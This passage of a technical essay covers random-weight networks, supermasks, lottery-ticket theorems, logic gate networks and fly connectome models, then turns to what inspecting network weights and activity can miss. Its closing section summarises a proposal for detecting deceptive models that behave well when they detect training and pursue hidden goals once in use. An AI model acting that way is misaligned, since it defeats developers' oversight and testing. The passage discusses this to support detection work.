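| Mask trained directly, with rescaling | 97.8% | 76.3% |
| Weights trained, no mask | 97.7% | 78.3% |

Rescaling multiplies the weights in each layer by the ratio of the layer's total number of connections to the number the mask keeps, so that signals don't weaken as connections are removed. The masks' scores are slightly inflated, because each is the best result from several levels of pruning.

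In another version, Zhou and colleagues gave all the weights in a layer the same size and left only their signs random. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 98.0% on MNIST and 76.5% on CIFAR-10. The common size only rescales the output, as a shared weight does in a layered ReLU network without biases. The mask must therefore fit the particular random signs, and it would no longer fit if new ones were drawn.

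The mask also contains a lot of information. The MNIST network has about 266,000 connections, so its mask takes up to 266,000 bits to store. The weight-agnostic digit network scored about 92% with an architecture that takes perhaps 7,000 to 21,000 bits to describe. Zhou and colleagues note that the mask and the seed of the random number generator are enough to reconstruct the masked network. The seed takes almost no space and has nothing to do with digits, so the information about digits must be in the mask.

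### Edge-popup

Later in 2019, *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* suggested a reason why Zhou's trained masks fell short of trained weights on harder images. Even if the probabilities stay the same, random choices about so many connections will almost never produce the same subnetwork twice, which makes the gradients noisy. The paper's own method, edge-popup, removes this source of randomness:

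1. Draw the weights at random, freeze them, and give every connection a score.
2. In each layer, use only the connections with the highest scores, for example the top 30%.
3. Run some training examples and work out, for every unit, whether a higher or lower input would reduce the error.
4. Raise the score of each connection whose signal would push its unit the right way, and lower the scores of the others.
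5. Repeat with the new top 30%.

Unused connections also get new scores, so they can return. If a connection runs from unit u to unit v with weight w, and u outputs z, the new score is

s − α · g · z · w,

where α is a small step size and g is the gradient, the rate at which the error rises as v's input rises.

Suppose two connections lead into v and only the one with the higher score is in use. Let α be 0.1 and g be −0.5, so the error falls if v's input rises. The connection in use has a score of 0.52 and sends v a signal of −0.4. The unused one has a score of 0.50 and would send 0.6. After one step their scores are 0.50 and 0.53, so the second connection replaces the first and v's input rises by 1.0, although no weight has changed. The paper proves that a swap like this lowers the error on the examples just used, provided the error varies smoothly enough.

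Edge-popup worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The random network was a Wide ResNet-50, a standard convolutional design with 69 million weights. With 30% of its connections, or 20.6 million, it classified 73.3% of the images correctly. ResNet-34, a smaller standard network, got the same score with 21.8 million trained weights. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%. The random network's weights were of equal size with random signs, and its score fell to 68.0% when they were drawn from a bell curve instead.

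Wider networks did better even when the mask kept the same number of connections, because there were more connections to choose from. Accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the connections, and lowest when it kept nearly all or nearly none. The number of possible masks is largest when half of the connections are kept.

Trained networks have long since passed these scores, but the scores still show how far choosing connections can replace training weights. Specifying which 20.6 million of 69 million connections to keep takes about 61 million bits, or about 3 bits for each connection kept. Although the network's weights are untrained, its mask could therefore store about as much information as 20.6 million trained weights, each rounded to one of eight levels.

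### The strong lottery ticket theorems

In 2020, three groups proved that a large enough random network contains a close copy of any smaller network of a given size. This claim is called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, "strong" because the subnetwork needs no training. It implies that the success of masks on digits and photographs isn't due only to those tasks being easy.

The earliest proof came from Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Take any ReLU network F with l layers and limits on the size of its weights. Draw a random network G with 2l layers. If G is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a mask for which

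|masked G(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε

for every input x of length at most 1. The masked network needs only about as many connections as F has, up to a constant factor.

The proof copies F one weight at a time. Two layers of G replace each layer of F, and a path through those two layers multiplies the signal by the product of two random weights. With enough paths, one of these products will be close to the target weight in F, and the mask removes the other paths. ReLU blocks negative signals, so each weight needs one path for positive inputs and another for negative ones.

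This wastes most of the random network. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) state the formula for the required width in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*. For a target with two layers of 100 units, an error of 0.01 and 99% certainty, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ units in each added layer. A network that wide could not exist in practice, and edge-popup clearly worked without one.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the width enormously. For a target with l layers of d units, their random network needs a width of about

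C · d · log(d²l / min(ε, δ)),

where C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. In the same example this is about 1,450 units times C. They save so much because they let several paths add up to one weight.

### One weight from ten random numbers

Suppose a signal x reaches a unit along ten parallel paths, which multiply it by these random numbers:

0.832, −0.471, 0.118, −0.913, 0.564, −0.237, 0.706, −0.682, 0.349, −0.094

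The unit adds up whatever arrives, so if a mask keeps some of the paths, the unit receives x times the sum of their numbers. Now suppose the target network has a weight of 0.44 here. The closest single number is 0.349, which is off by 0.091. But three of the paths together give

0.564 + 0.349 − 0.471 = 0.442,

which is off by only 0.002. The same ten numbers can imitate other weights too. For a target of −0.3, the mask can keep 0.706, −0.913 and −0.094, which add up to −0.301.

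With ten random numbers, a mask has ten choices if it must keep exactly one, but 1,024 if it can keep any subset. The subset sums lie between −2.397 and 2.569, so on average they are about 0.005 apart, and they are denser near the middle. Each extra random number doubles the number of subsets and so roughly halves the typical error, whereas a mask that keeps a single number needs twice as many to choose from to halve the error. An average error of 0.001 would take about a thousand random numbers if the mask could keep only one, but a dozen or so if it can keep any subset.

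Pensia and colleagues rely on a 1998 theorem by Lueker. It shows that a single set of random values, with a size proportional to log(1/ε), contains a subset that sums to within ε of each target between −0.5 and 0.5. They adapted the theorem to ReLU networks and tested it on a trained MNIST network with 397,000 weights and an accuracy of 97.19%. For each weight, they drew about 21 random numbers and searched by computer for the subset whose sum was closest to that weight. The resulting network had the same accuracy, and the search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

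The target network had been trained in the ordinary way before it was copied. The theorems also take a good network as given and prove that some mask reproduces it. They don't give a way to find a mask for a task that no one has solved yet. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient method can always find the best mask. Edge-popup often finds good masks, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

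Orseau and colleagues reached a logarithmic bound by a different method. They build each weight from pieces of decreasing size, much as a binary fraction is a sum of halves, quarters and eighths. Uniform random weights include too few small pieces, so they draw weights from a distribution that makes values between ⅛ and ¼ as common as values between ½ and 1. They also remove some of the earlier proof's restrictions on the target network.

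A counting argument explains the logarithm. A mask keeps or drops each of n paths, so there are at most 2ⁿ different sums. Coming within ε of every possible weight requires roughly 1/ε different sums, so n must be at least about log₂(1/ε). Pensia and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that no two-layer random network can do much better than theirs. Specifying a mask therefore takes at least as many bits as specifying the weights it imitates to the same precision.

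These theorems make it easy to overstate what a random network contains. A large random network "contains" a digit recognizer in the sense that a long enough page of random letters contains any short message, if the reader may cross out letters. The page also contains every other message of that length, and only someone who already knows the message can tell which letters to cross out.

### Masks for attention and transformers

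The 2020 theorems cover fully connected networks. Today's language models are transformers, which also use attention to move information between positions in a text. At each position, the network multiplies the signal by one weight matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much information flows between them.

Attention looks like a problem for masks, because pruning one random matrix can't turn it into an arbitrary matrix. Each entry would have to be either zero or the random value already there. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, get around this by treating the two matrices as one. If positions i and j have signals xᵢ and xⱼ, the strength of their match is proportional to

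xᵢᵀ · Q · Kᵀ · xⱼ,

where Q and K are the query and key matrices. Only the product QKᵀ matters, and each entry of that product is a sum over many paths, one for each component of the queries and keys. The subset-sum argument then applies, and attention needs no extra layers. The same trick works for the two matrices that carry the information itself.

The random attention mechanism needs queries and keys with d · log(Hd^(3/2)/ε) components, up to constants, where d is the size of the signals and H is the number of parallel attention mechanisms. This width does not depend on the length of the text. In a small test with one such mechanism, Otsuka and colleagues found that the error fell roughly as 0.8 · exp(−0.06n), where n is the number of components, so adding about twelve components halved it.

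The researchers extended the theorem to whole transformers, but only to those without normalization layers. Ordinary transformers include these layers, which keep signals at a standard size. The researchers also ran edge-popup on three versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, using text from Wikipedia. The masked random models came closer to the trained ones when the random query and key weights were about 2.8 times larger than usual, a factor that the proof had suggested. The experiment doesn't show whether masks could replace training in models anywhere near the size of current ones.

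### Random features and reservoirs

Instead of choosing connections, one can leave a random layer whole and train a readout on top of it. If the hidden units have random input weights wᵢ, the output is

u₁ · f(w₁·x) + u₂ · f(w₂·x) + … + uₖ · f(wₖ·x),

where training sets only the u's. The hidden units act as a fixed list of random measurements of the input, called random features. Finding the best u's is an ordinary linear problem, so training can't get stuck at a poor solution as it can with hidden layers.

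Malach and colleagues prove that in a network with one random hidden layer, a mask that removes only whole units, not individual connections, can do about as well as a trained readout if the layer is wide enough. A trained readout can match any such mask, because removing a unit is the same as giving it a readout weight of zero. The mask can approximate a trained readout because a wide layer contains many similar units, and keeping more or fewer of them has much the same effect as changing a readout weight.

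The link also exposes a weakness of both methods. Malach and colleagues cite a proof that, when inputs follow a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, approximating even one ReLU unit with random features requires either the number of features or the size of the readout weights to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Masks that remove individual connections avoid this problem because they can change what a hidden unit computes, while a readout can only combine the random features already there.

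A reservoir applies the same idea to signals that arrive over time. Its random connections form loops, so past inputs keep circulating, and again only the readout learns. Herbert Jaeger and Wolfgang Maass developed the approach independently in the early 2000s. A tiny case shows how random loops can provide memory. Suppose two units each add the current input to a fraction of their own previous value, with fractions 0.5 and 0.8. If they start at zero and receive one input and then another, they hold

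- current input + 0.5 × previous input
- current input + 0.8 × previous input.

Subtracting the first value from the second and dividing by 0.3 gives exactly the previous input. Nobody designed the units to store it, and almost any two different fractions would have worked. Recovering earlier inputs takes more units, and in a real reservoir old inputs gradually fade into noise.

### Random transformers

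Otsuka and colleagues report that in a 2021 study by Shen and colleagues, a transformer with a few random layers among its trained ones could match fully trained models at translation and language understanding. This suggests that trained layers can work around a few random ones, but it doesn't show how much the random layers contribute.

In 2024, Zhong and Andreas trained only the first and last layers of transformers and left all the middle layers random. The first layer turns each symbol into a list of numbers, and the last turns numbers back into symbols. Otsuka and colleagues report that such transformers solved toy tasks with high accuracy, and that wider ones did better.

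This gives training more control than a readout does. Training can adjust how the first layer represents each symbol, and so can search for a form that those particular random layers process usefully. The first layer can also hold a lot of information. With 100 symbols and a width of 1,000, it and the last layer together have 200,000 trained weights. But neither layer can combine symbols from different positions, because each handles one position at a time. If the task depends on how several symbols relate to each other, the random middle layers must combine them.

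### Reading AND from a random layer

A small calculation shows how a random layer can contain a logical function that nobody put there. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and three ReLU units with random weights and no biases:

- h₁ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.9x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂)

None of them computes AND, but the readout 0.784h₁ − 0.588h₂ − 2.353h₃ does.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Readout |
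|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

A suitable readout exists for any weights that give the layer at least one unit with two positive weights, one with signs + and −, and one with signs − and +. If signs are random, each kind makes up a quarter of units on average, so a layer of 20 units includes all three more than 99% of the time. The units can be linear for positive sums but must cut off negative ones. If they were linear everywhere, every readout would be a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, and no such sum equals AND.

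With more inputs, a linear readout can recover the AND of many different pairs from the same random layer. Hänni and colleagues (2024) posed the Universal-AND problem, which is to build one layer of units from which a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of m inputs, when only a few inputs are on at any time. One unit per pair would be enough, but 100 inputs would then take 4,950 units. They constructed a layer with fewer units, each connected to a small random selection of the inputs, and observed that a layer with dense random weights can also work.

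Other inputs that are on disturb the calculation for a given pair. In the example, a third input would add a random amount to each unit's sum, and the readout would no longer be exactly 0 or 1. A wide layer reduces this noise because the readout can average over many units that react to the pair in the same way but receive different disturbances. If too many inputs are on, the noise is too large for the readout to recover the answer. This AND is therefore less reliable than the exact NAND gate built by hand. Its readout also has to be fitted to a particular draw of the random weights.

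### What training does with the same problem

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained the layer as well as the readout. The main experiment used 1,000 units and 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. After training, every unit used every input and contributed to every answer. Training did not assign separate groups of units to separate pairs or produce sparse wiring like that of Hänni and colleagues. Each unit's weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, in what looked like a random pattern.

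Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the units fall into four groups according to their weights on those two inputs. The table shows what each group outputs when the bias is 0.05 and all other inputs are off.

| x₁, x₂ | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
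| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two, and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. With different readout weights, the same four columns can give any other function of the two inputs, including XOR. The two weight values nearly cancel on average (0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.25 is about 0.01), which keeps the disturbance from other inputs small.

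This is almost the same circuit as in a random layer. When Newgas froze the layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. Training the layer too reduced the error only by a constant factor. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on at once and the layer had few units, training sometimes left the layer at its random starting values and changed only the readout.

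The readout was very large, though, with 10 million weights connecting the 1,000 units to 10,000 outputs, compared with 100,000 weights in the layer below. (The outputs count every pair twice and include unused ones.) Newgas made the readout large on purpose, to test how much a limited number of units could compute. As a result, it determines whether an output computes AND or XOR, and for which pair. The layer makes all these functions available to about the same degree, although XOR needs larger readout weights.

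Newgas estimates that the square of the typical error grows as s²/d, where s is the number of inputs that are on and d is the number of units. By this estimate, the dense circuit beats the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues in large networks if s stays small. The argument uses several approximations, and the comparison means less at the sizes in the experiment because, with 100 inputs and 1,000 units, the formula for the sparse design would connect each unit to about two thirds of the inputs.

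### Logic gate networks

Logic gate networks leave the wiring random and train the operation at each unit. Each unit takes two inputs from the layer below, chosen at random before training. The connections have no weights, so training only has to pick one of the 16 possible functions of two true-or-false inputs for each unit.

As with step units, gradients can't normally train such an all-or-nothing choice. Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced a way around this in 2022. During training, signals can take any value from 0 to 1, and each gate has a smooth formula that agrees with its truth table at 0 and 1:

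| Gate | Formula |
|---|---|
| a AND b | ab |
| a OR b | a + b − ab |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab |
| a NAND b | 1 − ab |

Each unit starts as a mixture of all 16 gates, and training adjusts their shares. If a unit is half AND and half XOR, and both its inputs are 1, AND gives 1 and XOR gives 0, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the right answer is 1, a larger share of AND reduces the error, so gradient descent increases that share. After training, the gate with the largest share replaces the mixture.

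That last step can change a unit's output. A unit that is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 when its inputs are 1 and 0, but as a pure AND gate it outputs 0. Small changes like this can add up over many layers, so the finished circuit may make mistakes that the trained mixture did not.

Random wiring also limits which signals a layer can combine directly. If a layer of 1,000 units receives 100 signals, a particular pair has only about an 18% chance of meeting in at least one unit. But two of the 16 gates pass on one input and ignore the other, so a signal can travel through several layers until it reaches a unit that also receives the signal it needs to be combined with. Two more gates invert one input and ignore the other, and another two always output the same value. Six of the 16 gates therefore disconnect at least one input, as a supermask would. Training thus chooses part of the wiring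 when it chooses the gates. The finished circuit has no weights and stores the choice of gate in four bits per unit.

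## Evidence from the wiring of animal brains

Gaier and Ha took the idea of weight-agnostic networks from precocial species, which are animals that can do a great deal before they have had time to learn. Newly hatched lizards and snakes flee from predators, ducklings soon swim and feed themselves, and turkeys recognize predators by sight shortly after hatching.

These animals show that a brain can work without learning from experience. The strengths of its connections may still matter a great deal, because evolution could have set those strengths as well as the wiring.

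### Behaviour that animals do not have to learn

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. One of his reasons is that animals have little time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Engineers, by contrast, trained one system that answers questions about images on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many answers.

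Early competence could still come from very fast learning, so deer mice provide better evidence. Closely related species dig burrows with different tunnels, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason for innate abilities. Suppose two species are equally capable as adults, but one performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive to breed. Learning is worth the delay when useful facts, such as where to find fruit, change within a lifetime. Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the content of each map depends on the place.

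### Why a genome has to contain rules

A genome could list every connection in a very small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, the contact points through which one neuron signals to another. Naming one neuron out of 302 takes about 8 bits, so listing the target neuron of every synapse takes fewer than 60,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024).

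For a human brain, such a list would be far too long. Zador's estimate goes as follows:

- The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, so it holds 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses.
- Naming one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so the full list takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more. His figures give a slightly smaller factor of about 600,000, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, and the total is still about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

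The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A rule can be much shorter than the wiring it produces. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

Zador uses "wiring" to mean both which neurons are connected and how strong the connections are. He suggests that in a large, sparsely connected brain, most of the information needed to describe the wiring specifies where the connections are, and each strength adds only a few bits. Similarly, the digit network's architecture takes thousands of bits to describe, while its shared weight takes fewer than three. But the number of bits is a poor guide to what matters for the task. Specifying a connection's target takes 37 bits and its sign takes only one, yet the wrong signs can ruin a circuit.

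### A small network that generates a larger one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules could produce a network that works immediately. They used a small network to represent the genome and a larger one to represent the brain. Every unit in the larger network has a binary label. The small network receives the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them.

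A toy rule shows how this saves space. Give each of 1,000 units a ten-digit label, and set each weight to 1 if the two labels start with the same digit and to −1 if they don't. That one rule sets a million weights. The small network can represent far more complicated rules, and Shuvaev and colleagues found useful ones by repeating three steps:

1. Train the large network on the task for a short time.
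2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with those the small network generates, and start again.

For the digits, they did this 500 times. The scores below are for test images, using the generated weights without further training.

| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Score with generated weights | Score after ordinary training |
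|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The method also worked on two video games. In one of them, the large network played almost as well as a trained one even after being compressed about 3,500-fold.

The generated networks are not weight-agnostic. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights of the digit network, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Each connection needs something close to its own weight, although a short rule can supply all of them. The rule behind the 94% score is a small network with 1,973 numbers, which would take about 8,000 to 16,000 bits at 4 to 8 bits each. That seems similar to the amount of information in the architecture of Gaier and Ha's digit network, which is estimated at 7,000 to 21,000 bits.

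Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compression would keep only features useful for many tasks, but it didn't for the simplest images. A network that started with weights generated for digits learned to recognize clothing more slowly than one that started with random weights. For photographs, however, weights generated for CIFAR-10 helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as a direct copy of all the trained weights did, although the small networks that generated them contained 92 times fewer numbers.

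Ordinary training often taught a simulated cheetah to move in odd ways, such as sliding along on its back, while the compressed networks learned only conventional running. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted faster.

The method has a serious weakness as a model of evolution, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike evolution, it follows gradients and copies what the large network has learned back into the "genome." The experiment shows that short descriptions of competent networks exist for these tasks, but not that natural selection could find them.

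### A fruit fly brain with one fitted number

The fruit fly offers a more direct test, because researchers have used electron microscope images to map the neurons in its brain and their connections. Such a map is called a connectome. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the fly's connectome to simulate 127,400 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds its inputs to a total that slowly decays, and fires a brief pulse, or spike, if the total reaches a threshold.

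| Part of the model | Source |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | the connectome |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | its predicted chemical messenger |
| Threshold, rate of loss and delays | earlier measurements and models |
| Effect of a single synapse | fitted by Shiu and colleagues |

Each connection's weight is its number of synapses, times +1 or −1, times W, the fitted effect of one synapse. Shiu and colleagues set W to 0.275 millivolts so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They fitted nothing else and did not train the model on a task.

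In this model, W is a shared weight if each synapse counts as a separate connection. A pair of neurons joined by 100 synapses is then like the NAND gate with extra copies of its hidden units.

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of their model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% held. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because most of the tests came from a screen in which the usual result was no movement. They activated 106 types of neuron with light and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of them produced movement. Predicting no movement for every type would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%. It is still impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 active types with one false alarm, and 84% of its predictions outside the screen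 held.

Some of these predictions were not obvious. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt solutions. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not fully suppress it on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. Two groups of neurons in the antennae also connect directly to the same grooming neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons block the second group, an effect that can't be seen from the direct connections alone.

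### How much the fly model depends on its weights

The fly model tolerates some change in W. Lowering it by 30% reduced the share of correct predictions from 91% to 85%, and raising it by 30% reduced the share to 88%. But Shiu and colleagues also adjusted the sensory input to compensate, and they tested a much narrower range of values than Gaier and Ha did.

As in McCulloch and Pitts's networks, the fixed threshold prevents the model from working at every shared weight. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. Each input fades while the neuron is still responding to it, so the model's equations imply that a single spike must arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses to produce that rise. If W were ten times smaller, the spike would have to arrive through about 1,600 synapses.

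Changing individual weights disrupts the model more. With the real connectome, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the connections, MN9 fired in only one of 100. A test closer to Gaier and Ha's would keep the sign of every connection but make all connections equally strong, regardless of how many synapses they have. The paper's robustness checks don't include this test, so it is unclear how much of the fly model's success comes from the wiring and signs alone.

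The signs of the connections matter. About a quarter of fly neurons use glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit, and Shiu and colleagues normally treat it as inhibitory. When they treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Neurons differ in ways that a connectome doesn't record, and these differences can change what a circuit does. Suppose a unit receives its own previous output through a connection of weight 1 and multiplies it by a gain g. After a single input of 1, its outputs are 1, g, g², g³, ... The signal soon fades if g is 0.5 but lasts forever if g is 1, so the same wiring can either lose an input or retain it. Recording the unit at two successive moments is enough to work out g.

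In a conference abstract, *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in larger networks. They used one simulated network to represent the brain and a second with the same wiring but not the same gains and other unit properties. After they adjusted the second network to match the activity of a few recorded units in the first, it could predict the activity of unrecorded units well above chance, but the predictions failed without the wiring diagram. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network.

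They got these results in simulations, including two based on fly circuits, so the method has yet to be shown to work on real recordings. But the results suggest that a wiring diagram rules out many possibilities while still leaving more than one. Shiu and colleagues gave all neurons the same properties and still made good predictions, perhaps because they mostly tested whether a neuron would respond at all. They warn that the model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right.

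In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) fixed the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-detecting circuits, then fitted the unknown properties by training the network on a visual task. Shiu and colleagues count 734 free parameters in that model and one in their own. The trained network predicted real neural activity, but this result can't show what the wiring does without training.

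Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm for nearly 40 years, yet Shiu and colleagues cite recent work in which the diagram was a poor predictor of how activity spreads from neuron to neuron. This is partly because worm neurons also signal through chemicals released outside synapses. The fly model fails for similar reasons. It wrongly predicted that a neuron called Usnea would not affect feeding, and a follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea works through such chemicals. The model also assumes that neurons are silent unless something excites them, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect in the model.

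Wiring can still be very informative about particular circuits. Researchers predicted from the connectome alone that three subtypes of Dm3, a visual neuron in the fly, help the fly see shapes and edges, and later recordings confirmed this (reviewed in Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*).

It is harder to show that an animal's wiring is better than random wiring. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) compared the fly's visual wiring with a random network of the same size on a motion task. After five training steps, the error was 0.51 for the fly wiring and 0.70 for the random network. But both networks had started from weights trained on the fly wiring. When both started from random weights, the fly wiring's advantage disappeared. The fly wiring also had no advantage over networks that Dhiman made by swapping connections while keeping the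 number into and out of each neuron the same.

This is a good warning about unfair comparisons but weak evidence that the wiring doesn't matter. Training lasted only five or ten steps. If the error is averaged over the direction's two coordinates, as is usual, always answering zero would score 0.5, so neither network had learned anything useful yet. The swapped networks were also too similar to the original, since they kept roughly 70% of its connections.

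### Where the analogy fails

The fly's connections are graded, because the number of synapses in each one serves as a weight. Kyllmann and Keesey point out, however, that synapse counts do not translate directly into the strength of a connection's effect, and that a connectome is a snapshot that leaves out later changes. A precocial animal may therefore depend on inherited connection strengths as much as a trained network depends on its weights.

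Innate behaviour also arose through optimization, because evolution is a search. Zador describes it as having tested countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for how engineers train networks, because that training has to do what both evolution and learning do in animals.

The analogy may work better for tolerance to imprecise weights. Zador notes that synapses are noisy and their strengths may not be specified very precisely. If so, natural selection would favour circuits that keep working when the strengths vary somewhat, much as Gaier and Ha's search favours architectures that work at several shared weights. But an animal's circuits only have to tolerate the variation that occurs in real brains, which need not include every connection changing sign.

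## What inspecting weights and activity can miss

A connectome leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. With an artificial network, an inspector can have the complete record: every weight, every connection, every unit's activation function, and every unit's output for any input. Computation can still be hidden in such a network, in any of three senses:

- The weight values do not show it. The four-connection XOR network has the weights w, w, w and w, and nothing in that list suggests XOR.
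- The training data never exercised it. A digit classifier might have a unit that responds only to a mark that no training image contains.
- Nobody who reads the network understands it, although all of it is open to view.

A computation can be hidden in one of these senses and not in the others. The XOR network's weights don't reveal what it computes, but a reader can follow its wiring in a minute, and the four possible pairs of inputs exercise every part of it. With large language models, much of the difficulty is in understanding what the weights and activity mean. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI write that the activations and weights of transformers are "not directly comprehensible", partly because single units become active in patterns that match no human concept.

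### The argument from equal weights

Weight-agnostic networks suggest a short argument against relying on weights:

1. A network can perform a task when all its weights are equal.
2. Equal weights carry no information about the task.
3. So weight values alone cannot show what a network computes.

The hand-built NAND gate is enough to establish the first premise, because it works at every nonzero shared weight. The networks that Gaier and Ha evolved give it weaker support, because their performance depends on the shared weight.

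A small change to the XOR network illustrates the second premise. If a linear unit replaces the inverting one, the output becomes

y = |w · (wx₁) + w · (wx₂)| = w²(x₁ + x₂),

which is zero only when both inputs are 0. The network now computes OR, and its weights are still w, w, w and w. Even a diagram of the wiring would look the same, because the two networks differ only in one activation function. With ten functions to choose from for each of the two hidden units, 100 architectures share this wiring and these weights.

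But the second premise depends on what counts as a weight. Equal weights carry no information only if the list of weights leaves out missing connections. Gaier and Ha's software, for example, stores a network as a square table of weights, with 0 for each missing connection. For the XOR network, which has two inputs, two hidden units and an output, the table has 25 entries, of which 4 are w and 21 are 0. The positions of the zeros show which units are connected. In the digit network's table, they would contain thousands of bits of information about the task.

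On that reading, it follows only that the weight values are not enough to determine what some networks compute. This doesn't show that the architecture is enough for most networks, since the textbook XOR network computes XOR, OR or AND depending on two of its weights. Few inspectors would look at weights without the architecture anyway, because a weight means little until one knows which connection it belongs to, and nobody can run a network from a list of weights alone.

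The argument matters more for methods that summarize the weights, such as by their sizes or by how far training moved them. If all of a network's connections share one weight, a histogram of the weights would have a single bar regardless of what the network does.

### Reading the wiring instead

One can also inspect a network's wiring. Gaier and Ha did this with the pole network and could explain how it swings up the pole, which its weights did not show.

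That example shows that small networks can be readable, but it is less clear that equal weights make them so. In an ordinary network, a reader can start with the largest weights and leave the small ones for later. When all connections share one weight, the reader has to count paths instead, as with the three inverting units that together triple the force on the cart. This is easy with a handful of units but would take far longer for the much larger digit network.

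Gao and colleagues try to make transformers readable by training them with sparse connections, much as Gaier and Ha's search favored networks with few connections. After training, they look for the small circuit that does each task, holding all the other units at their average output.

### Gates that never switched during training

A network's weights and wiring determine everything it could do, including things it has never done. A record of its activity shows which parts it has used. In *Training Trace Priors*, working notes he had posted by mid-2022, Adam Jermyn proposed using such records to discourage hidden behaviour.

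Jermyn is worried about deceptive models, which have goals their developers don't share, behave well whenever they can detect that they are in training, and pursue those goals once they are in use. He argues that such a model needs some machinery to determine when and how to change its behaviour, and that this machinery must stay inactive throughout training. Otherwise the model would do badly at its task, and training would correct it. Machinery that training rarely activates is therefore suspicious, because nobody has tested it.

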